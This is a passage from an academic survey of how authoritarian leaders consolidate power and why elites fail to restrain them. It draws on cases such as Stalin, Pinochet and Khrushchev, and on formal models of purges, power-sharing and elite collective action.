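Leaders who came to power in a coup purged most at the beginning, when their risk of being overthrown was low. For roughly their first six years, they were clearly more likely to purge than other leaders. Those who came to power by other means were least likely to purge at the start, when a coup was most dangerous to them. The results were similar when Sudduth also left out purges of people associated with the previous government, so the new leaders were doing more than clearing out the old regime. Some turned on the men who had put them in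 office. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in 1969, dismissed three members of the Free Officers' group that had helped him. One of them organized a coup, but other officers refused to join it, and Nimeiry's forces arrested and executed its leaders.

The timing fits Sudduth's theory, but the cause could run the other way, since early purges may explain why new leaders who took power by coup face so few coups. Sudduth also found that leaders purged more often, and removed higher-ranking officers, when their estimated coup risk was below its usual level for their country. But the model used to estimate coup risk already included how the leader took power and how long he had held it, so this result is not fully independent of the timing. The evidence is stronger against the idea that leaders purge mainly when they are in most danger than it is for the idea that weakness among the elite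 causes purges.

Some leaders gain power in larger jumps. Timoneda and Chin find large and rapid increases in personalization after failed coups. A failed coup gives a leader a strong motive to act against his colleagues and reveals information he can use against them. It can therefore weaken his allies by more than the loss of the people who took part, since it may let him take several steps at once.

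### One gain opens the way to another

A leader may also choose his early moves for what they make possible later. Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, criticizes Svolik and those who build on his work for focusing on whether elites rebel and saying too little about how leaders choose among tactics. In Cheung's account, successful leaders make a series of increasingly disruptive moves, each of which brings some immediate benefit and makes stronger moves possible.

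Mahathir Mohamad's rise in Malaysia is one of Cheung's examples. The ruling party, UMNO, had long-established rules and a collective leadership. From the mid-1980s, Mahathir appointed people personally loyal to him, changed the party's rules and created ways of making policy outside its usual channels. By the late 1990s, he was strong enough to remove his deputy and main challenger.

Cheung tested the argument on 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004 with a Markov model, which estimates how likely each tactic is to follow a leader's current one. The tactics depended on each other more than outside conditions alone could explain. This is good evidence that the order of moves matters, but it cannot show that leaders planned the whole sequence. A leader who took whatever opportunity his last success had created might produce the same pattern. The leader in the table above also doesn't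 need to know at 0.1 how he will get from 0.5 to 0.6.

### Stalin and the Politburo

Joseph Stalin became general secretary of the Soviet Communist Party in 1922, which gave him influence over appointments throughout the party. When Lenin died in January 1924, Stalin was one of several senior leaders and less famous than Leon Trotsky, who had led the Red Army during the civil war. Stalin sided with Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Trotsky, who lost his post as war commissar in 1925. He then broke with Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1926, with the support of Nikolai Bukharin and his allies, he removed both men and Trotsky from the Politburo.

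Two years later, Stalin turned against Bukharin. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly met Kamenev to discuss Stalin, but Kamenev no longer had a Politburo seat or a following. Bukharin lost his own seat in November 1929, and his ally Alexei Rykov lost his in December 1930. Each group that helped Stalin remove his rivals also removed people it would later need as allies.

*And Then There Was One!* describes how Stalin gradually defeated his actual and potential rivals and eventually brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal authority. The chapter quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides the history of supreme power in the Soviet Union into only two periods, oligarchy and dictatorship, and says that dictatorship existed only under Stalin.

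The mass killings came late in this sequence. In a 1956 speech, Nikita Khrushchev told the party that 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934 had been arrested and shot. Sudduth argues that a leader can carry out a large violent purge only if he already fully controls the police or other coercive bodies. On that view, the terror of the later 1930s made Stalin more secure, but it also showed how much power he had already gained.

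Stalin's career fits Svolik's model well in one respect: each victory left fewer people able to resist the next. It fits less well on what his partners knew, because the expulsions were formal party decisions that everyone in the leadership knew about. His partners more likely misjudged how far he would go, or how much power he would gain from controlling appointments, than whether he was acting against their common rivals.

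### The Chilean junta

Chile's dictatorship looks like another example. After the coup of September 1973, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police ruled together as a junta and at first talked of rotating its leadership. In 1974 Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, became head of the executive and then president. In July 1978 the junta expelled the air force commander, Gustavo Leigh, by then its most outspoken critic of Pinochet, and most of the air force's generals left with him.

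In the standard account, Pinochet reduced the other commanders to a rubber stamp and used promotions and retirements in the armed forces to remove possible rivals. Barros, in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, began with much the same view but gave it up after reading the dictatorship's records, including verbatim transcripts of the junta's secret meetings. The records show that Pinochet gained the presidency but never held absolute power.

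The rules the junta adopted in 1974 and 1975 partly separated executive from legislative power and required unanimity for its decisions, so Pinochet could not make laws over another commander's objection. When he later tried to combine the two powers under himself, the navy and air force commanders blocked him. Barros interprets the 1980 constitution as a compromise that ended this conflict. Because the constitution left the junta's structure unchanged, outsiders could easily mistake it for a device to keep Pinochet in power.

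The constitution also created institutions that kept the regime from deciding the result of the 1988 plebiscite by itself. Pinochet lost, and a civilian president took office in March 1990.

Not all scholars accept this interpretation. Patricio Silva's chapter on Pinochet in *Dictators and Autocrats* (2022), edited by Klaus Larres, is still subtitled "the emergence of one-man rule in Chile". But the transcripts are strong evidence about the junta's own decisions, and they weigh against counting Chile as a completed case of personal rule. They provide less evidence of how much Pinochet could do through the army and the executive without asking his colleagues.

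Barros attributes the limits on Pinochet to the long-standing division of the Chilean military into separate services. This division also helps explain why expelling Leigh strengthened Pinochet less than similar expulsions strengthened Stalin. Leigh's seat on the junta belonged to the air force, so when Pinochet removed his rival, the new air force commander, Fernando Matthei, took over both the seat and the right to block decisions.

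## Why do elites who could stop a leader fail to act together?

Chile's commanders kept their power to block Pinochet, but other once-strong elites have lost theirs. In Indonesia, the army began as an equal partner in Suharto's regime but became an instrument of his presidency. Mexican presidents learned to break up alliances inside the PRI, which ruled the country for most of the twentieth century, and gradually pushed the party aside. In Russia, Vladimir Putin at first faced powerful businessmen, security chiefs and officials from Boris Yeltsin's time, but he steadily neutralized them.

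A 2026 article in *Political Studies Review* uses these cases to question the common view that leaders concentrate power mainly where elites are weak. If weakness were the only explanation, strong elites would keep their power. People who could stop a leader might not do so for at least four reasons, each of which predicts resistance under different conditions.

| Explanation | Why an ally holds back | When resistance is more likely |
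|---|---|---|
| Free riding | He hopes a colleague will take the risk | Few others could stop the leader |
| Distrust between factions | He fears a rival group will side with the leader | The factions want similar things, or only one of them is strong |
| Unequal information | He doesn't know what his colleagues have heard or how they will react | Allies learn the same things at the same time |
| Gain from a colleague's fall | He expects some of the victim's power or income | The leader threatens many allies at once |

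Several of these reasons can apply to the same person. A general may hope that the party will act, doubt that it would support him if he acted first, and want the defense minister's job.

### Leaving it to someone else

Regime insiders are generally safer under a leader who has to worry about them, whether or not they helped to restrain him. But anyone who confronts the leader may lose his income, his freedom or his life. Each insider is therefore tempted to free ride by letting others take that risk.

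Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of *n* ministers could stop the leader by confronting him. Every minister would gain *b*, but each one who acts pays a cost *c*, which is smaller than *b*. A lone minister would act. If there are several and they can't agree on who should do it, each may stay passive with some probability *q*. He is indifferent between acting and waiting when

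*b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)*,

so that *qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b*. The chance that nobody acts is *qⁿ*.

If the personal harm from acting is a quarter as large as the benefit of stopping the leader, the chance that nobody acts is 6 percent with two ministers, 18 percent with five and 21 percent with ten, and it never rises above 25 percent. If the harm is 80 percent as large as the benefit, the chance is 64 percent with two ministers and 78 percent with ten. Free riding can therefore explain frequent failure only where the harm from resisting is large relative to the benefit, as it often is in a dictatorship. Ministers would avoid the problem altogether if they could agree in advance on who would act.

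In Boix and Svolik's model, an ally is more willing to rebel if he expects others to join him. If he can free ride, the same expectation makes him less willing, because the others can win without him. The two accounts differ on how a strong party should affect the army. A strong party should make officers more likely to move against the leader if they need its help, but less likely if they can leave the job to it.

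### What coup attempts show

The *Political Studies Review* article tests this on 2,515 autocracy-years, each covering one authoritarian regime in one year, from 1946 onward. It measures resistance by counting attempted "reshuffling" coups, in which insiders try to replace the leader but keep the regime. It counts attempts by military elites and party officials separately, and includes failed attempts because they also show that elites resisted.

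The author combined several indicators into one measure of party strength and another of military strength. A year without a coup attempt may mean that elites were content, or that they were unhappy but did nothing. The statistical model allows for both possibilities and lets the effects of elite strength differ between countries.

Military coup attempts were less common where parties were stronger, and attempts by party officials were less common where militaries were stronger. The model's predicted probability of at least one military attempt is above 50% for a regime whose party has little or no power, but would fall almost to zero if the same country developed a strong party. The higher figure presumably applies to years when elites are discontented, since coup attempts are much rarer than that in an ordinary year.

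A further test uses the army's equipment. Forces that rely on armored vehicles are slow and hard to use in cities, and they lose the advantage of surprise, which makes a coup harder for them. If party officials know this, they have less reason to wait for the generals. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanization went with a 12 percent higher likelihood of a party-led coup attempt. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a likelihood of 2 percent would rise to 2.24 percent. The direction supports the theory, but the effect is small in absolute terms.

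The author concedes that distrust between factions could produce the same main pattern. When only the army is strong, a general planning a coup can be fairly sure that nobody else can save the leader. Once the party is strong too, it may side with the leader, so the general hesitates. Kaire (2024), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues more broadly that conflicting interests can prevent elites from agreeing on when or how to challenge a dictator, even when he shares a great deal of power. On this account, the general may be willing to take a risk but unable to find a partner he trusts.

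Mechanization might help distinguish free riding from distrust. Tanks are awkward to use in a coup, but the author argues that they are not awkward for protecting the leader from a plot within the party. Party officials who feared the army's loyalty to the leader would therefore have no reason to become bolder as the army mechanized. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a plot inside the palace can be over within hours, and an army that is slow to overthrow a leader may also be slow to rescue him.

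Coup attempts are also a narrow measure of resistance, because they don't capture elites who delay, withhold information or weaken the networks through which a leader distributes favors. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite collective agency and the state*, argues that elites can make a ruler's threats less credible by making them harder to carry out. If ministers all refuse an order, for example, they may stop a leader without attempting a coup.

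A strong party may also keep the leader in check so well that officers have little to rebel against. The statistical model is designed to separate contented elites from passive ones, but it has no direct measure of contentment. The tests also don't show that leaders gained more power where elites stayed passive. They provide fairly good evidence that one elite group tends to rebel less when another is strong, and weaker evidence that free riding is the reason.

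### Keeping allies differently informed

In Svolik's account of gradual power grabs, allies struggle because they cannot see clearly what the leader is doing. *Ruling the Ruling Coalition* (Luo and Rozenas 2023) examines a formal model in which the leader also decides which allies learn what. In the model, he faces a trade-off between holding power safely and gaining more of it.

Cabinets and parliaments give allies the same information. In the model, this keeps the leader's risk of removal low but gives him few opportunities to expand his power. If he informs only some allies, he can divide them and perhaps take power from them, but he is also more likely to lose everything.

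For example, if a leader who wants to remove his defense minister accuses him in front of the cabinet, the other ministers can judge the evidence together and see how their colleagues react. If he instead shows a file to the interior minister alone, the others don't know what it contains or whether the interior minister has already chosen a side. They may hesitate long enough for the leader to remove the defense minister. But the interior minister also learns that the leader is worried about the army, and may decide that this is a good time to change sides.

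Luo and Rozenas use this trade-off to explain why some rulers undermine power-sharing institutions that help keep them in office. A ruler who mainly wants to survive has good reason to keep a working cabinet, but one who wants to rule without it may accept more danger for a time. The argument is theoretical and would be hard to test, since outsiders rarely know what a dictator told each of his ministers.

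### Adding people to the coalition

A leader can also make a plot harder to organize by bringing more people into the ruling coalition, though this means sharing money and influence with them during a crisis. Timoneda (2020), in *Institutions as Signals*, gives the example of a coalition of ten in which five members are secretly plotting and one more defection would bring the leader down. If he adds five supporters, the plotters have five of fifteen members and need three more for a majority.

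A plotter will have difficulty finding those three people because the leader can choose newcomers who have few ties to each other or to existing members. The plotter can't be sure how a newcomer will respond when approached, and a single mistake may expose everyone involved.

In Timoneda's account, the leader then gives the newcomers visible posts in a party or legislature. A senator who has publicly praised the leader will have trouble finding a place under whoever overthrows him, which gives the senator more reason to stay loyal. The appointments also show junior officers that the leader has support, so they are less likely to join a coup once it has started. Timoneda considers this safer than a purge in some crises, because a leader who doesn't know who is plotting may remove loyal people and frighten the rest.

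Rafael Trujillo did this in the Dominican Republic after he took power in 1930. He faced serious challengers within his own coalition and lacked explicit US support. In about six months, he built a political party with branches across the country, gave important posts in it to rural supporters, strengthened the Senate and made loyal elites senators. He ruled for about thirty years, and the repression for which he became notorious was more common later in his rule.

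The case illustrates Timoneda's theory but can't show how much the new party and Senate helped Trujillo survive. Timoneda also cites the political scientist Leonardo Arriola's finding that African leaders who enlarged their cabinets were less likely to fall to a coup. This is broader evidence that larger coalitions can protect leaders, but free riding and distrust could explain it as well as dilution could. A larger cabinet has more members who might leave resistance to others, and more whom a plotter doesn't know well enough to trust.

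### Profiting from a colleague's fall

Some allies want to restrain the leader but fail. Others may help him remove a colleague, as Stalin's partners did in the 1920s, because they expect to be better off.

Suppose a minister receives benefits worth 15 a year and has a 2 percent chance of losing his post each year. If he helps the leader purge a colleague, his benefits will rise to 20, but his yearly risk will rise to 6 percent because fewer people will be left to protect him. If he values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, his position is worth about 127 without the purge and 130 with it, so he helps. If he values them at 95 percent, the figures are about 217 and 187, and he refuses. Allies who expect to lose office soon may also help, because they have less reason to value future benefits.

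In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied what happens when allies look further ahead. In their model, any group with more than half of the power in the current coalition can eliminate the rest. The survivors can then do the same to each other, even if they promised not to.

Suppose a leader has 5 units of power and his two ministers have 4 and 3. Together the ministers have 7 of the 12 units, enough to remove the leader. But the weaker minister refuses to join because the stronger one could then eliminate him. He also refuses if the leader proposes removing the stronger minister, because he would be left alone with the more powerful leader. All three stay in place, and the leader is protected because the ministers cannot trust each other.

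If a fourth man with power 10 joins them as leader, the other three have 12 of the 22 units. They can remove him safely, because the three who remain will protect each other as before. Each of them would be foolish to help the leader instead, because he could dominate any smaller group that included him. In this model, strength alone does not keep a leader in office. Whether his allies remove him depends on whether they would be safe from each other afterward.

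The model assumes that everyone knows everyone else's power and correctly foresees each later purge. Real allies can misjudge both, which is one way they end up helping a leader who later destroys them. The model also assumes that the stronger side always wins. *Frenemies* (Cuttner 2021) treats the outcome of a fight between a dictator and his elites as uncertain, and finds that an alliance among elites can lead to more purge attempts. Defeating several rivals at once would bring the dictator more power than defeating one, so he may think it worth the risk.

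Cuttner also studies a leader who rewards one ally for helping him against another. The reward makes the helper more powerful and so harder to purge later. This limits how often the leader can use one ally against another, unless he can take the reward back.

Some elites may surrender power deliberately. Fan (2023), in *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics*, models a similar contest in which players can give up part of their power. Those outside the ruling group can do this in advance to discourage others from overturning the existing arrangement. The weak survive, but power becomes more centralized. A prince may therefore knowingly give up command of his troops because he considers it the safest choice.

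Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, note research suggesting that many dictatorships are a balance among factions that can't defeat each other, so one person doesn't necessarily end up with all the power. Members of such a regime may dislike one another but still avoid a fight because it could cost them the income they already have.

### When elites act in time

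Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues first tried to remove him as Soviet leader in June 1957, when most of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, turned against him. But Defense Minister Georgy Zhukov refused to accept the Presidium's decision, demanded a meeting of the much larger Central Committee, and used military planes to bring its members to Moscow (Torigian 2022, *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*). *She Saved Him* argues that Ekaterina Furtseva, a Central Committee secretary and the only woman in the leadership, did the most to organize Khrushchev's rescue.

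Khrushchev's opponents had a majority in the highest party body and still lost. According to the Cold War International History Project, the outcome was far from certain before the Central Committee met, but by the third day it was clear that the committee, the army and the security services would back him. Torigian argues that the rules of communist regimes were too ambiguous for a vote to settle such a struggle. A leader who was losing in one body could appeal to another, and the army and police had to decide whose orders to follow.

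The plotters of 1964 prepared better. Leonid Brezhnev, Nikolai Podgorny and others spent months sounding out members of the Central Committee, including regional party chiefs. Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, supported them, and they brought in the defense minister before they acted. In October, they called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea and confronted him in the Presidium. The Central Committee approved his removal the next day, and he did not resist.

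Khrushchev had made the plot against him easier by threatening many officials at once. Party rules adopted in 1961 required regular turnover in party committees, and in 1962 he split regional party organizations into separate industrial and agricultural branches. His deputies also had reason to fear that he would replace them. Officials might have benefited from the fall of one colleague, but they had less to gain from a leader who made all their jobs insecure. The organizers took most of the risk, so other members of the Central Committee could join late, when supporting the plot was relatively safe.

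The plot against Khrushchev could still have failed. Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, uses archival sources to challenge the view that unpopular policies made his fall inevitable. Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures, timing mattered, and the plotters thought they were running a high risk. Khrushchev was even warned through his son, who had heard about the conspiracy from a former bodyguard of one of the plotters, but he only asked a colleague to look into it and went on holiday.

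The plotters also had to protect themselves from whoever replaced Khrushchev. They divided his two main offices, making Brezhnev party leader and Alexei Kosygin head of government, and the Central Committee resolved that one person should not hold both posts again. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, this made it less likely that one survivor could immediately turn on the rest. Brezhnev eventually pushed out rivals who had helped bring him to power, including Alexander Shelepin in 1975 and Podgorny in 1977, but by then the men who removed Khrushchev had had more than ten years of relative safety.

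## How evenly must power be divided for a bargain to last?

Khrushchev's colleagues divided his offices between two men, and intuitively a bargain should last longest when power is fairly even. In Boix and Svolik's model, allies lose their hold over a leader as his share of power, *λ*, grows. Adam Przeworski, Gonzalo Rivero and Tianyang Xi argued in 2015 that a ruler and an opposition with balanced forces can credibly share the benefits of office through regular elections.

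But a leader who is no stronger than his allies this year may get a chance to become stronger than them next year. Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, studies what might stop him from taking that chance. In this model, an even balance of power is neither necessary nor sufficient for peace, and evenly matched sides may be especially likely to fight.

### What a leader has to pay for peace

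The model has a leader and a single opposition, which can stand for his allies acting together. The leader's power, *p*, is his chance of winning a fight against the opposition. Government yields an income of 1 each period, and the leader decides how to divide it. If they fight, the winner pays a one-time cost, *k*, and keeps all the income from then on, while the loser gets nothing.

The allies can't always fight the leader, and their chances to do so become rarer as he grows stronger. When they can't fight, he pays them nothing and sometimes gets an opportunity to increase his power, up to a physical limit. That limit depends on things like military technology, geography and logistics, and advanced AI might raise it.

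When the allies can fight, the leader has to pay them immediately, because they know he will stop paying once the danger has passed. If his power stays fixed at *p*, the price of peace is

*S = (1 − p)(1 − (1 − δ)k) / (1 − δμ)*,

where *μ* is the chance that the allies are unable to fight in a given period and *δ* is again the weight both sides put on the next period. The leader has only the current period's income to spend, so he can't buy peace if *S* is greater than 1.

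In an invented example, *δ* = 0.9, victory costs three periods' income, and the allies are able to fight with probability (1 − *p*)². A leader with power 0.2 must pay them 83 percent of the period's income, and one with power 0.9 must pay 64 percent. But a leader with power 0.5 would have to pay 108 percent, which he doesn't have. The leader can pay enough to keep the peace if his power is below about 0.41 or above about 0.81, but not in between.

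A weak leader can pay his allies not to fight because they will soon be able to threaten him again and can expect another payment. A very strong leader can do the same because his allies would probably lose a fight. A leader of middling power may be unable to, because his allies have a good chance of winning now and may have to wait a long time for another opportunity.

The result depends heavily on the cost of fighting. If victory cost only one period's income, the leader couldn't afford peace when his level of power was between 0.13 and 0.87. If it cost four periods' income, he could afford peace at any level of power, and his allies would have no credible way to stop him from increasing his power to the physical limit.

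### A limit below the physical limit

Allies who expect the leader to become stronger demand more than *S*, because they are giving up a chance to fight him while he is still weak. So his potential power matters as well as his current power. The table continues the example for a leader who starts weak, with power of, say, 0.1. It assumes that he gets a chance to increase his power in one out of every twenty periods when his allies can't fight.

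| Physical limit on the leader's power | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.41 | Peace. He grows to the limit, where he is still fairly weak. |
| 0.41 to 0.54 | Peace. He stops growing somewhere below the limit. |
| 0.54 to 0.63 | Either he stops below the limit and there is peace, or he grows to the limit and there is conflict. |
| 0.63 to 0.81 | Conflict. He grows to the limit and later has to fight. |
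| Above 0.81 | Peace. He grows to the limit and seldom has to pay anyone. |

At both extremes there is peace, but the leader always takes as much power as he physically can. If that limit is 0.9, his allies will eventually be able to threaten him in only one period out of a hundred, and they will receive nothing in the other ninety-nine.

In the middle of the table, the two sides can settle on what Luo calls a "permissible" limit, which is lower than the physical one. The allies let the leader's power grow up to this limit but fight if it goes further. The limit holds only if the allies would want to fight after a violation and the leader would rather stop than face them. With a physical limit of 0.5, for example, any permissible limit from about 0.34 to 0.41 could hold. The allies would prefer the lowest and the leader the highest.

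Restraint fails when the physical limit on the leader's power is higher because he gains more by growing to that limit and later fighting. If he stops at 0.41 and keeps the peace, he can expect an average of 0.65 per period. If he could reach 0.7, growing to that level and later fighting would be worth about 0.75, so he would not stop. If he could reach only 0.55, the same plan would be worth 0.56, so he would do better to stop.

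### How suspicion can cause the conflict it predicts

Even where a limit on the leader's power could hold, the two sides may fail to settle on one. If the allies suspect that the leader wants all the power he can get, they will demand more for peace as he grows stronger, and eventually more than he can give. If he expects this, his best option is to become as strong as possible before the fight. Each side's suspicion leads the other to behave as it feared, although both would be better off with a bargain.

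Talking helps them avoid this outcome, but it also weakens the allies. A leader who has broken a strict limit can apologize and propose a looser one, and the allies will accept because they prefer it to fighting. He can foresee this, so the strict limit no longer deters him. Luo finds that if the two sides can always renegotiate, only the loosest permissible limit lasts, which is 0.41 in the example.

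A higher physical limit can sometimes make strict restraint easier. In the example, when the physical limit is 0.45, the strictest permissible limit that can hold is about 0.37. The leader has little room to grow, so he knows the allies won't fight over a small violation. If new weapons raise the physical limit to 0.55, a small violation could be followed by a much larger one. The allies are then more willing to fight early, and they can hold the leader to about 0.32. At a physical limit of 0.60, the leader's temptation to violate the permissible limit has become the main problem, and the strictest limit that can hold is back at 0.37.

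This stricter restraint risks conflict. At a physical limit of 0.45, the two sides are sure to keep the peace, but at 0.55 mutual suspicion could break it. Luo concludes that someone designing a regime might have to choose between restraining the leader as much as possible and making peace certain.

The model is more useful for showing such relationships than for its numbers, since nobody has measured a physical limit on a dictator's power. It also assumes that both sides know exactly how strong the leader is and that his opponents act as one. Allies who miss small violations, or who each wait for the others to resist, would find it harder to enforce a permissible limit than the opposition in Luo's model does.

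### Strengthening allies cuts both ways

A leader can make his promises more believable by giving allies control of troops or territory, but the allies can then use this power against him. Iraqi governments have at times granted autonomy to the oil-rich Kurdish north. Meng and colleagues point out that the Kurds' militia, the Peshmerga, made it risky for Baghdad to break these deals. But when the central government was weak after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used their existing government and army to make the region independent in practice.

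In Chad, a 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defense ministry among the three main sides in a civil war. The sides were supposed to merge their forces, but before they did, the defense minister, Hissène Habré, turned his troops on the government and won in 1982. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) uses the case to show why a leader may refuse to share power even when he knows that refusing will lead to a revolt.

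Suppose that control of the regime is worth 100 and that a fight would destroy 20 of it. If the allies have a 40 percent chance of winning, a fight today is worth 32 to them and 48 to the leader. Now suppose that giving them command of some troops would raise their chance to 70 percent. They could then get 56 by fighting and would accept nothing less, which would leave the leader with at most 44. He therefore prefers to fight now, when he can expect 48.

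Both sides would do better if the allies took 40 and left the leader 60. But the allies can't credibly promise to settle for 40 once they have the troops. This commitment problem is the allies', whereas most theories of power-sharing concentrate on the leader's. If the troops raised their chance of winning to only 60 percent, the allies would demand 48, and the leader would share power and keep 52.

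Fighting can also break out when the leader is willing to share power. Allies who expect a power-sharing deal next time may accept a temporary payment now, because the later deal will make them stronger. This gives the leader a reason to delay the deal. In Paine's model, he sometimes offers only money, and the allies sometimes respond by revolting.

In an extension of the model, strengthening a leader's allies can keep the peace. If institutions are weak, the leader may later close the parliament or dismiss the ministers he agreed to accept. Stronger allies leave him fewer opportunities to do so, which can make a deal worth accepting. This works only if the allies don't become so strong that they prefer to attack, or that the leader would rather fight than share power.

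### Three conditions for sharing power

Meng and colleagues set out three conditions for a leader to share power:

- His allies can credibly punish him if he doesn't.
- They are willing to leave him in place if he does.
- He is willing to accept the loss of income and control.

Ahmadou Ahidjo, the first president of Cameroon, took office without broad support, and his rivals could credibly threaten to remove him. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire had much less to fear at the start, because he had led a mass independence movement and many people saw him as the father of the country.

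Scholars disagree about whether allies in postcolonial Africa were generally willing to leave a leader in place. Philip Roessler expects power-sharing across ethnic groups to cause conflict, because rivals who join the government can more easily stage a coup but still can't trust the leader's promises. Anne Meng agrees that a place in government makes a coup easier, but argues that some institutional concessions also stop the leader from consolidating power, so rivals can expect to keep their share.

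History may explain part of this difference. Meng and colleagues summarize research by Paine, who finds that power-sharing failed more often in countries that had contained large precolonial states, where earlier wars and slave raids had left groups with little reason to trust each other. In other countries, sharing cabinet posts usually worked.

A leader may also reject a deal that would keep him safely in office. If he cares about his total income rather than survival alone, he may prefer to exclude his rivals, keep them weak, and take most of the money for as long as he can. He may eventually face a revolt, but only after years of higher income. Sometimes his own supporters oppose the deal. Generals, for example, often resist bringing former rebels into the army because doing so would reduce their influence and force them to serve beside people who killed their comrades.

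### Regimes founded in rebellion

Former rebels often share military power more successfully than other rulers. Meng and Paine collected data on African regimes from 1960 to 2017 for *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* (2022). Regimes founded in rebellion broke down less often than other dictatorships and had fewer coups. Their leaders were also more likely to appoint a defense minister, usually a high-ranking member of the rebellion, instead of keeping the post themselves.

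This is surprising if armed colleagues are mainly a danger, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Meng and Paine argue that long wars make the dilemma less severe. A rebel leader has to delegate to his commanders to win battles, so by the time they take power, they have relied on each other for years. Luo suggests that such experience helps the two sides avoid the mutual suspicion that can ruin a bargain.

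The pattern has other possible causes. Victorious rebels typically replace the old army with their own, which removes many of the officers most likely to oppose them. Rebel movements that win long wars may also have been unusually united from the start. The finding shows that rulers with armed allies can face few coups, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing power.

Not all rebel victories produce durable regimes. *From Rebelling to Ruling* argues that in Africa, whether they do depends on how power was distributed among the rebel organizations before victory and on the communal structure within them. Commanders who served in the same movement may trust each other, but leaders of separate armies may become rivals once their common enemy is gone.

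### When each side needs the other

Rebel leaders and commanders also need each other's skills during the war, and that kind of dependence can protect an unequal bargain. In *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, Shih, Zhang and Liu model a dictator and a lieutenant with different skills. One may know how to fight foreign enemies and the other how to find internal ones. If a serious threat arises and nobody with the right skill is available, the regime collapses and both lose everything.

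Each crisis the lieutenant resolves gives him more followers and more control over the state. Eventually he may be strong enough to overthrow the dictator, but he may still hold back because he could need the dictator's skill in the next crisis and can't be sure a replacement would be as good. The dictator has the same reason not to purge him. The regime can therefore remain peaceful even when one of them could certainly defeat the other.

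The period when the dictator and his lieutenant are closest in power is more dangerous. In the model, the dictator is certain to win a struggle until the lieutenant has resolved a given number of crises, and the lieutenant is certain to win after he has resolved two more. In between, neither knows who is stronger. Both may then decide to strike, which can lead to civil war. They fight because each thinks he might win, whereas in Luo's account evenly matched sides fight because the leader can't offer enough to keep the peace.

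Shih and colleagues also find that a leader who can expect to live safely after losing office has less reason to purge a talented lieutenant. They suggest that the generous retirement benefits Deng Xiaoping gave to senior Chinese officials, including some who had been purged, may have contributed to China's relative political stability. An ally who can offer the leader a safe retirement may thus protect himself better than one who only matches the leader's strength.

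### Where competition for power leads

Most of these models have only two sides, but Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, studies how power shifts among any number of players who keep investing in it. The players might be individuals, families or factions, and their power might be money, connections or weapons. Their power declines unless they maintain it, and the faster they try to build it, the more they must invest for each additional unit.

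In every period, the players compete for a prize worth 1. If player *i* has power *xᵢ*, the chance that he wins is

*exp(axᵢ) / Σ exp(axⱼ)*,

where the sum covers all the players and *a* measures how strongly power affects the result. Everyone has some chance of winning, even a player with no power.

Players invest most in power when they are closely matched, because a little more power then most affects their chances of winning. If three players start out nearly equal, they keep up with one another and remain equal. If one is far ahead, catching up would take too much investment, so the other two let their power decline and he becomes a dictator. If two are close together and well ahead of the third, they keep up with each other while the third stops competing.

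Only three kinds of outcome can last in the model: equality, an oligarchy of equally powerful players, or a dictatorship. Equality can mean that everyone has as much power as possible or that nobody has any. The outcome depends on where the players start, so rough equality can maintain itself only if they are already close enough to equal in power.

It also depends on how many players there are. When *N* players are equally powerful, a small increase in one player's power raises his chance of winning at a rate of

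*a(N − 1) / N²*.

Equality at full power lasts only if the marginal benefit of power to each player is greater than the marginal cost of maintaining it. With *a* = 4 and a marginal cost of 0.3, the benefit is 1.0 for two players, 0.64 for five and 0.31 for twelve. For thirteen it is 0.28, so equality breaks down because each player faces too many strong competitors for maintaining full power to be worthwhile. Small oligarchies and dictatorships can survive in much larger societies. A small ruling group therefore has an advantage in sustaining a bargain, as it does in overcoming free riding.

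When players are already close in power, making power more decisive by increasing *a* gives each one a stronger reason to keep up and allows equality to last in larger groups. But if one player is well ahead, it encourages him to pull away faster.

Papazyan presents the model as an explanation for why power becomes concentrated in large societies, and argues that current trends toward inequality will not correct themselves. That is a strong conclusion from a model without data, and it depends heavily on some of the model's assumptions. Each player lives for one period and does not plan for his successors. If the players were patient enough, equality at full power would become the only stable outcome, because the temporary loss from catching up would be small compared with the lasting benefit. The players also can't form coalitions, so a dictator faces many weak rivals one by one. Real allies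 may be able to combine against a leader whom none of them could match alone.

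## How is personal rule measured, and how common is it?

The models in the last few sections give the leader an exact amount of power. Nobody can observe this amount directly for a real dictator, and both he and his allies may have reasons to hide it. Researchers therefore score what outsiders can see a leader do. A leader who makes his cousin head of the secret police when nobody stops him is probably stronger than one who has to accept a colleague's candidate. Political scientists call a dictatorship under personal rule "personalist".

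### Eight signs of a powerful leader

In *Power Concentration*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) built an index of personal rule from eight indicators. They scored every dictatorship in their data, including those with weak leaders, for each year from 1946 to 2010.

| Indicator | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|
| Security police | The leader bypasses the military hierarchy to choose their head, appoints a relative or close friend, or creates a new agency |
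| Paramilitary force | He creates an armed force outside the army's chain of command, such as Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard |
| Party executive | He chooses or vetoes the members of the ruling party's top committee |
| Rubber stamp | That committee approves his decisions without any reported disagreement |
| Appointments | He personally controls who gets high posts in the government, army and party |
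| New party | He or a close ally founds a party to support the regime |
| Military promotions | He promotes officers who are loyal to him or come from his own group |
| Military purges | He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial |

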